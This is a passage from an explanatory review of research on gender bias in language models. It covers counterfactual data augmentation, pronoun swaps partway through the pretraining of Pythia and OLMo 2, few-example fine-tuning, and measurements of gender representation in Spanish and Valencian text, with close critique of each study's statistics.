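- **Pronoun resolution:** how readily the model links "she" to each job, correlated with the share of women in that job in the United States.
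- **Sentence similarity:** whether the model finds "A nurse is walking" closer to "A woman is walking" or to "A man is walking". They again correlated the difference with the share of women in each job.
- **DisCo:** how many of the words the model uses to fill a blank depend on gender, averaged over sentences such as "Maria studied [blank] at college". One version uses names and the other uses nouns such as "poetess".

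| Measure | Public BERT-Large | More dropout | CDA from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun resolution, accuracy (F1) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The two correlations help with the question of totals and contexts because they compare jobs with each other. A male lean of the same size for every job would not change them, so their fall is evidence that CDA weakened gender associations, whatever it did to the general lean. But the result for sentence similarity is uncertain, because its standard deviation across five rounds of fine-tuning was 0.21.

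The comparison between methods is also uneven. Webster and colleagues trained the CDA model from scratch but only trained the public BERT for another 100,000 steps with more dropout. They also had no equivalent of the BabyLM control, a new model trained on ordinary text with every sentence repeated. Still, dropout lowered several scores without changing the balance of the text, although it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

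CDA barely affected the DisCo score for names because the swapped words did not include names. In a follow-up experiment, Webster and colleagues continued training the public BERT on text that included copies with new names in place of those starting with A to M. The DisCo score for these names started at 3.9 and fell to:

- 2.6 when the new name always had the opposite gender.
- 2.5 when it always had the same gender.
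- 1.2 when its gender was random.

These results don't match how evenly each version balances the genders. If balance explained them, pairing each sentence with an opposite-gender copy should have worked best, because it gives each context equal numbers of male and female names. With random replacements, about three quarters of the names would still have the original gender. Replacing names with others of the same gender does not improve the balance, yet it lowered the score as much as the opposite-gender version did. Some of the drop may come from the extra training, or from breaking links between individual names and their contexts.

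Random replacement also lowered the score for names starting with N to Z from 2.5 to 2.0, even though Webster and colleagues had not replaced those names. They take this as a sign that CDA can weaken the link between a context and gender in general. When they trained a finished model further on only the swapped sentences, the correlations between gender and profession sometimes reversed.

The effect of mitigation during pretraining also partly lasted through fine-tuning. The models picked up gender associations again as they learned the sentence-similarity task, but the CDA and dropout models did so to a lesser extent than the public BERT.

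CDA does not remove all information about gender from the model. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how easily a classifier could predict a person's gender from BERT-large's internal representation of a biography, using a compression score that rises as prediction gets easier. In the last layer, the score was 23.1 for the original model, 20.3 when CDA was applied after pretraining and 12.0 when it was part of pretraining. Balancing the text from the start made a much larger difference, but gender was still easy to predict. Some of that information is legitimate, because a model can't interpret a biography correctly without linking "she" to a woman.

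### Text rewritten by a language model

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) replaced the lists of word pairs with a language model called the perturber. Qian, Ross and colleagues paid people to rewrite about 98,600 passages so that a chosen person had a different gender, race or age, then trained the perturber to do the same. It makes fewer grammatical mistakes than simple rules. One rule-based program changed "her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek", while the perturber correctly wrote "his".

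They used the perturber to rewrite RoBERTa's training text, 256 tokens at a time, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The rewritten passages replace the originals, as in CDS, so the corpus stays about the same size. They did this with 16 GB of text and again with 160 GB. In the table, 50% is ideal for CrowS-Pairs, and lower is better for the other measures. HolisticBias counts how often the model treats sentences differently when only the description of a person changes.

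| Measure | 16 GB: RoBERTa → FairBERTa | 160 GB: RoBERTa → FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% → 19.9% | 40.6% → 35.7% |
| Significant WEAT and SEAT tests | 53.5% → 40.0% | 60.0% → 36.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3% → 51.9% | 55.0% → 51.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6% → 63.2% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0% → 55.0% | 53.9% → 57.6% |

All the gender scores improved, some only slightly. CrowS-Pairs has only about 260 gender pairs, so the change from 52.3% to 51.9% is a difference of one pair. The age score got much worse with the smaller corpus, and the race score got worse with the larger one. Average accuracy on six language tasks changed by less than half a point.

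Like CDA, this method changes totals and contexts together, but it does not necessarily equalise them. When the program chooses a gendered word, it always changes the person to one of the other two categories. A man, for example, becomes either a woman or someone whose gender is non-binary or unspecified. Suppose "plumber" occurs with 95 men and 5 women, each in a separate passage, and the program changes them all. About 47 or 48 of the men would become women and 2 or 3 of the women would become men, so the word would then be strongly associated with women.

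In real text, a passage often mentions several people and the program changes only one, so many mentions stay the same. The three categories become equal if the program changes exactly two thirds of the mentions. If it changes fewer, some of the original association remains, and the association starts to reverse if it changes more.

The rewriting also introduces false statements. In one passage, Queen Victoria became "King Victor", an unmarried young man who had to live with his mother. Qian and colleagues accept this in research but warn against using the method where facts about real people matter, such as in detecting misinformation. They also note that the method weakens harmless associations along with stereotypes.

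They suggest follow-up experiments with different mixes of groups, such as training a model on text in which every person is a woman. Varying the mix would help show how each group's total affects the model, if the contexts stayed the same.

Trhlik and colleagues used the same perturber on the BabyLM corpus to change gender and race but not age. It changed someone's gender in 79% of the passages and someone's race in 6%. The resulting model was less biased than the CDA model and performed slightly better than the model trained on the original text.

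They suggest that the rewritten text was more varied and covered more kinds of bias. The wider coverage would matter here because the composite score includes race. Many of the changes may have worked like neutral rewriting, since about a third of the gender changes made a person non-binary or left the gender unspecified. The perturber may also have tidied up badly written sentences, which is how Trhlik and colleagues explain the better performance. A control corpus in which the perturber rewrote sentences without changing anyone's gender or race would show how much the tidying contributed.

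### CDA after pretraining

When CDA comes after pretraining, its effects are less consistent. Meade and colleagues gave four finished models another 2,000 training steps on CDA text from Wikipedia, compared with BERT's original million. As a separate treatment, they gave the same models 2,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout. The results for BERT were mixed, as the first section described, and so were those for the other three:

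| Model | SEAT: before | SEAT: CDA | SEAT: dropout | StereoSet: before | StereoSet: CDA | StereoSet: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 58.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 66.3% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

The dropout models are a rough control because their training text had no swapped words. For GPT-2, CDA and dropout raised the average SEAT score by the same amount, and their results were very close on each of the six tests in that average. The swapping probably had little to do with the increase, and further training on Wikipedia is a more likely cause.

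With CDA, ALBERT scored lower for stereotyping on StereoSet, but it also got much worse at telling meaningful sentences from nonsense. Its score on that test fell from 89.8% to 77.1%. Dropout caused almost the same fall. A model that understands the sentences less well may show fewer stereotypes for that reason alone.

On CrowS-Pairs, CDA lowered BERT's gender score from 57.3% to 56.1%, a difference of about three pairs, and left GPT-2's unchanged. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet alone. The CDA training was also very short, so these results provide little evidence about how CDA affects a model trained on balanced text from the start.

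### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Trhlik and colleagues argue that low-compute experiments with LTG-Baseline can predict what would happen in BERT. To test this, they applied debiasing methods to both trained models and measured how much each method changed composite bias and composite performance. The methods included CDA, CDS, dropout and two ways of removing gender information from a model's internal representations. The changes in the two models had a canonical correlation of 0.981.

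Unlike an ordinary correlation, a canonical correlation combines the bias change and the performance change into one number for each model, using the weights that make the two models agree as closely as possible, so it tends to be high even by chance. With eight methods, about the number the paper describes, two models whose responses were unrelated would have an average canonical correlation of about 0.68 if the changes were normally distributed. A value of 0.981 is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the 0.796 for LTG-BERT, the more heavily trained version of the small model.

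The correlation also doesn't show whether effects are the same size in both models. If every method had exactly half as much effect on the small model as on BERT, the correlation would still be 1. Methods with extreme effects can also dominate the correlation, and one method lowered both bias and performance much more than the others. The high correlation therefore supports using small models to find promising methods, but not to predict how large their effects will be in BERT.

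More importantly, all of these methods changed models that had already been pretrained. The main experiments assume that LTG-Baseline and BERT respond in the same way to changes in their pretraining text, and the comparison does not test this. Perturbation augmentation had a similar result in the much larger FairBERTa, which gives some support for the assumption. Training BERT on the original, CDA and repeated-sentence versions of its own corpus would test the assumption more directly.

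A match with BERT also does not show that the results apply to models that write text one word at a time, as most chatbots do. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same data and had them choose pronouns in sentences about people's jobs. The BERT-style models chose neutral pronouns much more often. Both kinds favoured male pronouns, the text-writing models slightly more so, though larger text-writing models used fewer of them. Models trained on the same text can therefore choose different pronouns depending on how they learn and how large they are. Trhlik and colleagues accordingly call for a similar low-cost stand-in for models that write text.

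## Pronoun swaps partway through pretraining

To save compute, researchers can test a change in pretraining text by returning to a saved checkpoint, altering the text that came next and rerunning only that part of the training. The original model serves as the control, since it was trained on the same documents in the same order and only the pronouns differ. Researchers have done this with two families of open models, near the end of pretraining in one and near the start in the other.

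### Replacing "he" with "she" in Pythia

Pythia is a family of 16 models that predict the next word, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Pythia* (2023), by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, reports an experiment on the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers took each model back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and reran the rest of training. They repeated the experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, starting 63 billion tokens before the end.

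These stretches make up 7% and 21% of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, but the swaps changed a much smaller share of the words. If masculine pronouns were 1% of the text, for example, the shorter swap would have changed 1% of 7%, or 0.07%, of the training text.

According to EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, the swap replaced all masculine pronouns. This removed "he" from the last part of the text, so it reversed the representation imbalance instead of evening it out. In the constructed corpus of the first section, the same swap would leave plumber with 100 female mentions and nurse with 400, and neither with any male ones, so the pronouns would no longer distinguish between the two jobs. Biderman and colleagues write that their setup isolates the effect of pronoun frequency. It keeps the rest of the text constant, but it changes the totals and the gender associations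 together, as CDA does.

Even with the swaps, the full training text probably had more masculine pronouns than feminine ones. If the original ratio was 3 to 1, as in Wikipedia, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training would lower the overall masculine share only from 75% to 70%, while doing so in the last 21% would lower it to 59%. The shorter swap would therefore hardly change a model that simply reflected pronoun frequencies across all its training text.

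The models had also already trained once on everything in the swapped stretch, with its original pronouns. Their version of the training text had only 207 billion tokens, so the last third of training was a second pass through it.

### Results on WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs

WinoBias normally tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to. Biderman and colleagues changed the task to choosing a pronoun for a person with a given job. In one prompt, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions for which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 means it has no preference for the stereotype.

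The score fell in all four models. In the largest, it fell from above 0.5 to below 0.5 during retraining, so the model ended up choosing the unstereotyped pronoun more than half the time.

The CrowS-Pairs score, based on a corrected version of the English gender items, also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had more bias to reduce. The scores fluctuated a lot during training, and the researchers leave open whether the models or the benchmark caused this.

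Their explanations for the effect of model size are hard to reconcile. They suggest that larger models show less stereotyping on WinoBias because these models can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, but show more bias on CrowS-Pairs because they are better at learning correlations. If greater capacity can account for both results, it doesn't explain much about either, though it may still explain why larger models respond more strongly to new text.

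To check general ability, the researchers used LAMBADA, in which a model predicts a missing word from a long passage. The swap caused no large drop in accuracy, but LAMBADA was not designed to test whether a model still uses "he" for a man. The altered text left names and nouns unchanged, so it referred to many fathers and men named James as "she". EleutherAI therefore recommends the retrained models only for studying the influence of pronouns.

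### When a general lean looks like less stereotyping

The adapted WinoBias score can fall even if the model's gender associations stay the same. Suppose half the questions are about jobs stereotyped as female and half about jobs stereotyped as male. A model chooses "her" for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, so it scores 0.70. If retraining multiplies the odds of "her" by 9 for every job, the model will choose "her" for about 95% and 79%, and the score will fall to 0.58. The odds for the two groups still differ by the same factor.

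A general lean cannot easily explain the largest model's score, though. To score below 0.5 on evenly divided questions, a model has to choose "her" more often for jobs stereotyped as male than for those stereotyped as female. Part of an explanation is that the training rule corrects a model most where its prediction was furthest off. If a model gives "she" a probability of 5% after a sentence about a plumber and 75% after one about a nurse, training on "she" in both cases pushes the first prediction up much harder than the second. This would narrow the gap between the jobs but would not normally reverse it.

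The reversal could also be an artefact of a general preference for "her". If the stereotyped answer was "her" in only 48% of the questions, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.48. Separate results for the two groups of jobs would show how much of the fall came from this preference.

### Swapping pronouns only near certain jobs

The second experiment is more selective. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, present a general recipe for testing how training text affects a model, and they apply it to gender in OLMo 2, a newer family of models with public training data. They used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The steps were:

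1. **Select test items.** They took pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as one in which a developer argues with a designer because "he" or "she" dislikes the design. They kept the pairs in which the model identified the right person when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong one when it did not.
2. **Find documents.** They searched the text between two checkpoints for documents that mention the jobs in these pairs.
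3. **Rewrite them.** In documents about jobs stereotyped as male, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For jobs stereotyped as female, they did the opposite in a separate run. Software that analyses grammar decided between forms such as "her" and "hers".
4. **Retrain.** They restarted from the earlier checkpoint with the original settings and document order, three times on the rewritten text. They also repeated the training on the original text.
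5. **Compare.** They measured how much more accurate each model was on stereotyped sentences than on their opposites.

Unlike in Pythia, the swaps came early in pretraining, between steps 5,500 and 6,000 for the 1B model and between steps 2,000 and 2,150 for the 7B model.

| Model | Stereotype of the jobs | Test pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
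| 1B | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, including for jobs stereotyped as female, where the swap replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones. If the OLMo text mentions men more often than women, as most corpora do, that swap widened the imbalance while reducing the bias, so weakening a stereotype does not require making the total mentions of men and women more equal.

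The swaps may have greatly changed the totals of male and female words. They altered only a tenth of the documents, but those documents contain many pronouns, and the program changed every pronoun of the chosen gender in them, whether or not it referred to the worker. In the rebuilt BERT corpus, turning female words that make up 0.7% of the text into male ones would raise the male-to-female ratio from 1.4:1 to about 4:1. By the same calculation, the swap for male-stereotyped jobs could have left its stretch of text with more female words than male ones.

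### Why the 1B model changed more

Nadkarni and colleagues report that the 1B model started out more biased than the 7B model and that its bias fell further. They do not test why. The 1B model trained on rewritten text for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150. The researchers also changed a larger share of documents for the 1B model, and the two models were at different points in their training. These differences could have contributed, so the result does not show that smaller models are easier to change.

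The 7B scores are also less precise. With 18 test pairs, changing one answer shifts the accuracy by more than 5 points, and all three runs use the same pairs.

The researchers selected only pairs on which the model showed bias at the chosen checkpoint, so any disturbance, even a random one, could lower the bias on those pairs but not raise it. The repeated training on the original text is important because it shows how much of the fall would have happened without the pronoun swaps.

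### How the two designs compare

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the swap happened | Last 7% or 21% of pretraining | Early in pretraining |
| Which text changed | All text with masculine pronouns | Documents that mention selected jobs |
| Direction | Masculine to feminine | Either, depending on the stereotype |
| WinoBias question | Which pronoun suits the job? | Which job does the pronoun refer to? |

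The OLMo 2 results are better evidence of a change in gender associations, mainly because of the last row. The sentence in that row already contains "she", so a general preference for "she" should not affect whether the model links it to the developer or the designer. Using both directions also helps, because a general lean towards feminine pronouns could not explain both results.

The Pythia experiment covers more model sizes and a longer stretch of training. Its swap also does not depend on the test items, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues rewrote documents about the jobs they tested. They could check whether the effect is specific to those jobs by testing others. They made a similar check in an experiment on facts, where removing documents that mentioned both parts of a fact had little effect on other facts.

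That experiment also gives an idea of how much the most recent text matters. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents in which, say, "Paris" and "France" both appeared, the models learned fewer of the selected facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of a simple guessing rule. The models may have learned the facts they still got right from text earlier in training, and they may learn a job's gender association the same way.

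### Chance differences between runs

Differences between one original model and one retrained model can reflect random variation. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, followed BERT and RoBERTa through the second half of their training, when general performance had largely levelled off. For 923 jobs, they measured how much more probable "he" was than "she" at the start of a sentence such as "He is a nurse". In RoBERTa, the standard deviation of this ratio across checkpoints was 21% of its average for the steadiest job and 95% for the least steady. Between BERT models that differed only in their random seed, scores for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6.

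The fluctuations were about as large for common jobs as for rare ones, so more examples of a job in the text would not necessarily make its score more stable. Averages over many jobs vary less. Starting from the same checkpoint removes some, but not all, of the variation between seeds. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated exactly the same training, which they attribute to how the work is spread across processors.

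To account for variation between random seeds, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. They recommend applying a change to many copies and comparing each altered model with its own original, so that this variation largely cancels out. In a case study of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and pronoun resolution, this method let them measure effects that a single model might not reveal.

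Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models a second time with slightly different settings, repeated all their analyses and found that their results did not change significantly. Scores also fell at all four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, since four independent scores would all fall by luck only one time in 16. But the researchers report scores only for the second version, so the size of the fall in any one model is still uncertain.

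### Fine-tuning on ten sentences

If late training mainly changes which gendered words a model prefers, very little text might be enough to do it. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), Thakur, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a finished BERT on just 10, 50 or 100 altered examples. They chose examples in which BERT was much more confident of one gender than the other, and trained only on the gendered words. One version replaced these with neutral words such as "they". Another used phrases with both genders, such as "he or she". The table shows results for examples from Wikipedia:

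| Fine-tuning | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Meaningful words preferred to nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 60.3% | 84.2% |
| Neutral words, 10 examples | 55.5% | 60.3% | 84.0% |
| Neutral words, 100 examples | 56.5% | 60.8% | 83.6% |
| Both genders, 10 examples | 54.6% | 59.4% | 80.3% |
| Both genders, 100 examples | 54.5% | 58.0% | 78.7% |

Thakur and colleagues' results do not firmly support their conclusion that ten examples significantly reduce the tendency to favour one gender. In their more detailed results for ten examples with both genders, the CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of about 3 points across three runs, as large as the improvement. They also report two different StereoSet scores, 58.0% and 59.4%, for what appears to be the same 100-example setting. The phrases with both genders made the model noticeably worse at telling meaningful words from nonsense,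 which can lower a stereotype score by itself.

Another of their results shows how superficial such a change can be. When they replaced every gendered word with "person" in 100 examples, the CrowS-Pairs score fell to 50.6%, close to the ideal. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 1.0, the lowest possible value, presumably because the model had learned to fill every gap with "person". But the StereoSet score, which depends on the traits the model links to each gender, was still 59.5%.

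Their example outputs fit this explanation. For a sentence about someone who is good at cooking but not at their work, the original model filled in "she" and "her". The fine-tuned model filled in "he" and "farm", giving "farm work" instead of "her work". The pronoun changed, but the model may still link cooking with a gender, now male instead of female.

### Overwriting or a shift in pronouns?

The same question applies to Pythia. The late text may have overwritten what the models had learned about jobs and gender, or it may have added a preference for feminine pronouns on top of it. Four tests on the released models would help to tell these apart:

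- **Results by job.** If the odds of "her" rose by the same factor for every job, the associations survived. If the odds became similar across jobs, the late text weakened them.
- **People whose gender is clear.** A model that continues a sentence about "my father" with "she" has acquired a pronoun habit that overrides what it knows about the person.
- **Words that the swap left alone.** The late text still called people "man", "woman", "James" or "Mary". If "plumber" is still much more closely linked to "man" than to "woman", the change is confined to pronouns.
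- **Training on the original text again.** If the old associations return after a few steps, the model had probably kept much of what it needed to produce them.

The last test has a precedent in research on training models to behave safely. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models trained in the opposite direction after post-training returned quickly towards their pretraining behaviour. Even after a fast return, the later training may still affect the model. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point still gave higher probabilities to the text from the first round of fine-tuning. A full test should therefore compare the probabilities of the swapped text as well as the bias scores.

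Rewording the questions would be another useful check. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. Each model was asked 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The paper calls a preference deep if the model keeps giving the same answer across the everyday situations, and shallow if it does not. In Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, the share of prompts with a deep preference rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% after all of post-training, while the share with a shallow preference rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

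Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove, because further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for shallow ones. But deep preferences were rarer to start with. If these drops are shares of all prompts, deep preferences fell from 10.8% and shallow ones from 25.0%, so both fell by about two fifths. The method still works well for testing a pronoun swap. If a retrained Pythia model chooses "her" for a mover in the WinoBias prompt but "he" in stories, letters and job advertisements, the swap mainly changed how the model answers one kind of question.

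### When a change of data matters

Both pronoun experiments measured the models immediately after training on the altered text, so they show how quickly a model responds but not how long the effect lasts. The Pythia models had no further training. OLMo 2 still had almost all of its pretraining ahead, and the original pronouns in later text might have restored the associations. The two Pythia runs with 1.4 billion parameters cannot separate the effect of the swap's timing from that of its length, because the longer swap also started earlier.

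A direct test would apply the same swap to different models for equally long stretches at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, then measure each model after pretraining and again after fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a similar test with safety data. With ordinary text generation, starting the safety measures after about 20% of pretraining gave the strongest protection after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics. With a generation method that steers towards safer text, starting at the beginning worked best. So the best time to start can depend on how people use the finished model.

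Other research suggests that earlier changes last longer. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned in post-training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), small models kept more of what they had learned from post-training data if some of that data had already appeared in pretraining. Adding a lot of new material late can also do harm. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a high proportion of computer code helped models learn code when it was introduced early but hurt when it was introduced late, perhaps because the models had become less adaptable.

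None of these studies is about gender, but the work on BERT suggests a similar conclusion. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar recommend addressing bias during pretraining, because later methods did little to change how models encode gender. Pythia is a partial exception, since the answers from its largest retrained model changed substantially in the last 7% of training. By then, the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text can change the model, was approaching a tenth of its peak.

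The effect of timing may also depend on what the model is learning. In the same paper, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in training had little effect on whether Pythia memorised it word for word. For arithmetic and factual questions, the frequency of the relevant terms in the training text began to predict accuracy only after about 45% of training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. If gender associations followed the same pattern as arithmetic and factual questions, a swap late in training would affect large models more than small ones, as it did in Pythia.

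## Further training on Spanish text with the opposite gender skew

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) further trained existing models on a small amount of new Spanish, Valencian or English text, almost all of it about one gender. The pronoun experiments instead rewrote text already in the corpus. Derner and colleagues treat representation imbalance as a separate problem from stereotyping, and measured only the imbalance.

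### Counting references to people

In English, counting "he", "she", "man", "woman" and a few similar words gives a rough ratio of mentions of men to mentions of women. In Spanish, every noun has a grammatical gender, including "coche" (car, masculine) and "mesa" (table, feminine), so a count of masculine and feminine nouns would mostly include words that don't refer to people. Only about one noun or pronoun in ten referred to a person in Derner and colleagues' samples of parliamentary debates. Counting pronouns alone would miss many people, because Spanish often leaves out "he" and "she".

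Derner and colleagues therefore gave each sentence to GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model. Their prompt asked it to list every noun and pronoun except surnames, mark whether each one refers to a person, and give its grammatical gender. The prompt also contained five examples that the researchers had analysed by hand. In one, "my colleague Mr Allan Hofmann" reminds the citizens of Madrid that they are people with rights and responsibilities:

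| Word | Meaning | Refers to a person | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| colega | colleague | Yes | Masculine |
| Sr. | Mr | Yes | Masculine |
| Allan | Allan | Yes | Masculine |
| ciudadanos | citizens | Yes | Masculine |
| Madrid | Madrid | No | Masculine |
| personas | people | Yes | Feminine |
| derechos | rights | No | Masculine |
| responsabilidades | responsibilities | No | Feminine |

This sentence adds four masculine references and one feminine reference to the count, but it mentions only one man and a mixed crowd. Three of the masculine words refer to Allan Hofmann. The fourth, "ciudadanos", refers to the same citizens as the feminine "personas". The resulting ratio compares masculine and feminine words for people, and it can differ a lot from the ratio of men to women in the text.

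Derner and colleagues checked the method on 100 hand-labelled sentences in Spanish and 100 in Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia. GPT-4 Turbo did best of five models, with an F-score of 90% in Spanish and 84% in Valencian. (An F-score combines the share of the right words that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.) These scores also cover all the nouns that refer to things. The researchers do not report a separate score for words that refer to people, the only ones that affect the ratio.

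### Ratios in Spanish and Valencian text

They took two random samples of 1,000 sentences from each corpus or group of corpora:

| Text | Language | Male to female, in the two samples |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | Spanish | 4.0 and 3.9 to 1 |
| Web pages | Spanish | 4.0 and 4.5 to 1 |
| Global Voices, a news site | Spanish | 4.5 and 4.4 to 1 |
| News collected for translation research | Spanish | 6.0 and 5.2 to 1 |
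| University of Alicante bulletin | Valencian | 2.2 and 2.9 to 1 |
| Regional government documents | Valencian | 2.7 and 2.4 to 1 |
| Valencian Parliament proceedings | Valencian | 2.4 and 2.0 to 1 |

The English versions of the Spanish sentences had ratios between 1.1 and 3.4 to 1, but Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the two languages directly. They used a short list of gendered words to count the English and found 55 in the first parliamentary sample, compared with 677 references to people in the Spanish. The English list doesn't include "teachers", but the Spanish "profesores" counts as male even when it refers to a mixed group.

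They defend this choice by pointing out that a writer can name both groups, as in "profesores y profesoras". Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, add that readers tend to picture men when they read masculine generics. Both arguments are reasonable, but counting these words as male makes the ratio harder to interpret. A text with 100 references to individual men, 100 to individual women and 100 masculine plurals for mixed groups would have a ratio of 2 to 1.

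Words such as "persona" and "víctima" have the opposite effect because they are always feminine, whoever they refer to. Derner and colleagues consider words with a fixed gender a minor problem, since they make up only 5.8% of the references to people in the Spanish samples. But most of these words are feminine, and feminine references are scarce, so fixed-gender words account for 24% of feminine references. Leaving out every such word, masculine or feminine, would raise the overall Spanish ratio of masculine to feminine references from 4.6:1 to 5.9:1.

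Derner and Batistič left out general words for "person" when they adapted the method to Czech and Slovenian. They also counted verbs and adjectives, which can show a person's gender in those languages. A Czech sentence in which Petra takes a breath and picks up the phone therefore has three feminine references, one for her name and two for the verbs. Ratios from the two versions of the method are not comparable.

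### Training on stories about one gender

Derner and colleagues ran the training experiment on three open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They asked GPT-4o to write very long stories only about men or only about women, then used these to make three datasets of 5,000 sentences in each language. The male-to-female ratio was about 100 to 1 in the first dataset, 1 to 100 in the second and 1 to 1 in the third, which alternated sentences from both kinds of story.

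The researchers continued pretraining each model on one dataset at a time for fewer than 20 steps. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Each model then continued ten story openings in the language of its training data. The settings included a senior management meeting, a parliamentary session, a hospital, a hair salon and a wedding-planning event. Each continuation was about 100 tokens long, and the researchers repeated the whole set five times. They counted references to people with GPT-4 Turbo in Spanish and Valencian, and with the word list in English. The table shows the average number of male references for each female one:

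| Language | Model | Before | Stories about men | Balanced | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Spanish | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.81 | 3.77 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Spanish | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Valencian | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21 | 6.63 | 2.82 | 0.98 |
| Valencian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47 | 4.52 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| Valencian | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77 | 5.90 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
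| English | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| English | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

In all nine cases, the ratio rose after training on stories about men. It fell somewhat after balanced training and came close to 1 after training on stories about women.

The near-parity probably depends on how long the training lasted. Short training moves a model only part of the way towards the new text, which would explain why the balanced stories left a clear male majority. The stories about women shifted the output much further in the same direction, and training happened to stop when the output was about even. More steps might well have produced a female majority. Derner and colleagues kept the training short because longer training made the stories more repetitive, and they don't report the ratios after longer training.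 Anyone using this method would have to measure the output and adjust the amount of training.

In Spanish, training on stories about women divided the male-to-female ratio by 2.5 to 3, while training on stories about men multiplied it by only 1.2 to 1.5. This makes sense if the models already predicted men more often, because the stories about women would then have corrected their predictions more.

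The best evidence that the skew mattered is the difference between training on stories about men and training on stories about women, because GPT-4o wrote both sets from nearly identical instructions. The cause of the fall after balanced training is less clear, since GPT-4o's style could explain part of it. The researchers also report only one trained model for each combination, so their error bars cover variation in a model's output but not variation between training runs. Both the training text and the test were fiction, so the models might still write mostly about men in news reports.

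### Even totals with stereotyped settings

Derner and colleagues did not test whether the models' stereotypes changed, which they list as a limitation. Such a test would require analysing the roles and descriptions given to each person.

An even total could hide a stereotype, as it did in the reweighted corpus of the first section. Suppose a model initially produces 9 male references for each female one in half of the settings, such as parliament, and equal numbers in the other half, such as a hair salon. If training divides the odds of a male reference by 3 in every setting, the male-to-female ratios become 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. If every setting has the same number of references, the total is even, but the odds in the two halves still differ by a factor of 9.

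The researchers chose the ten settings to cover stereotypes about both genders, but they report only the total for all ten. Calculating a separate ratio for each setting from the existing stories would show whether the gap between parliament and the hair salon narrowed or the whole set shifted towards women.

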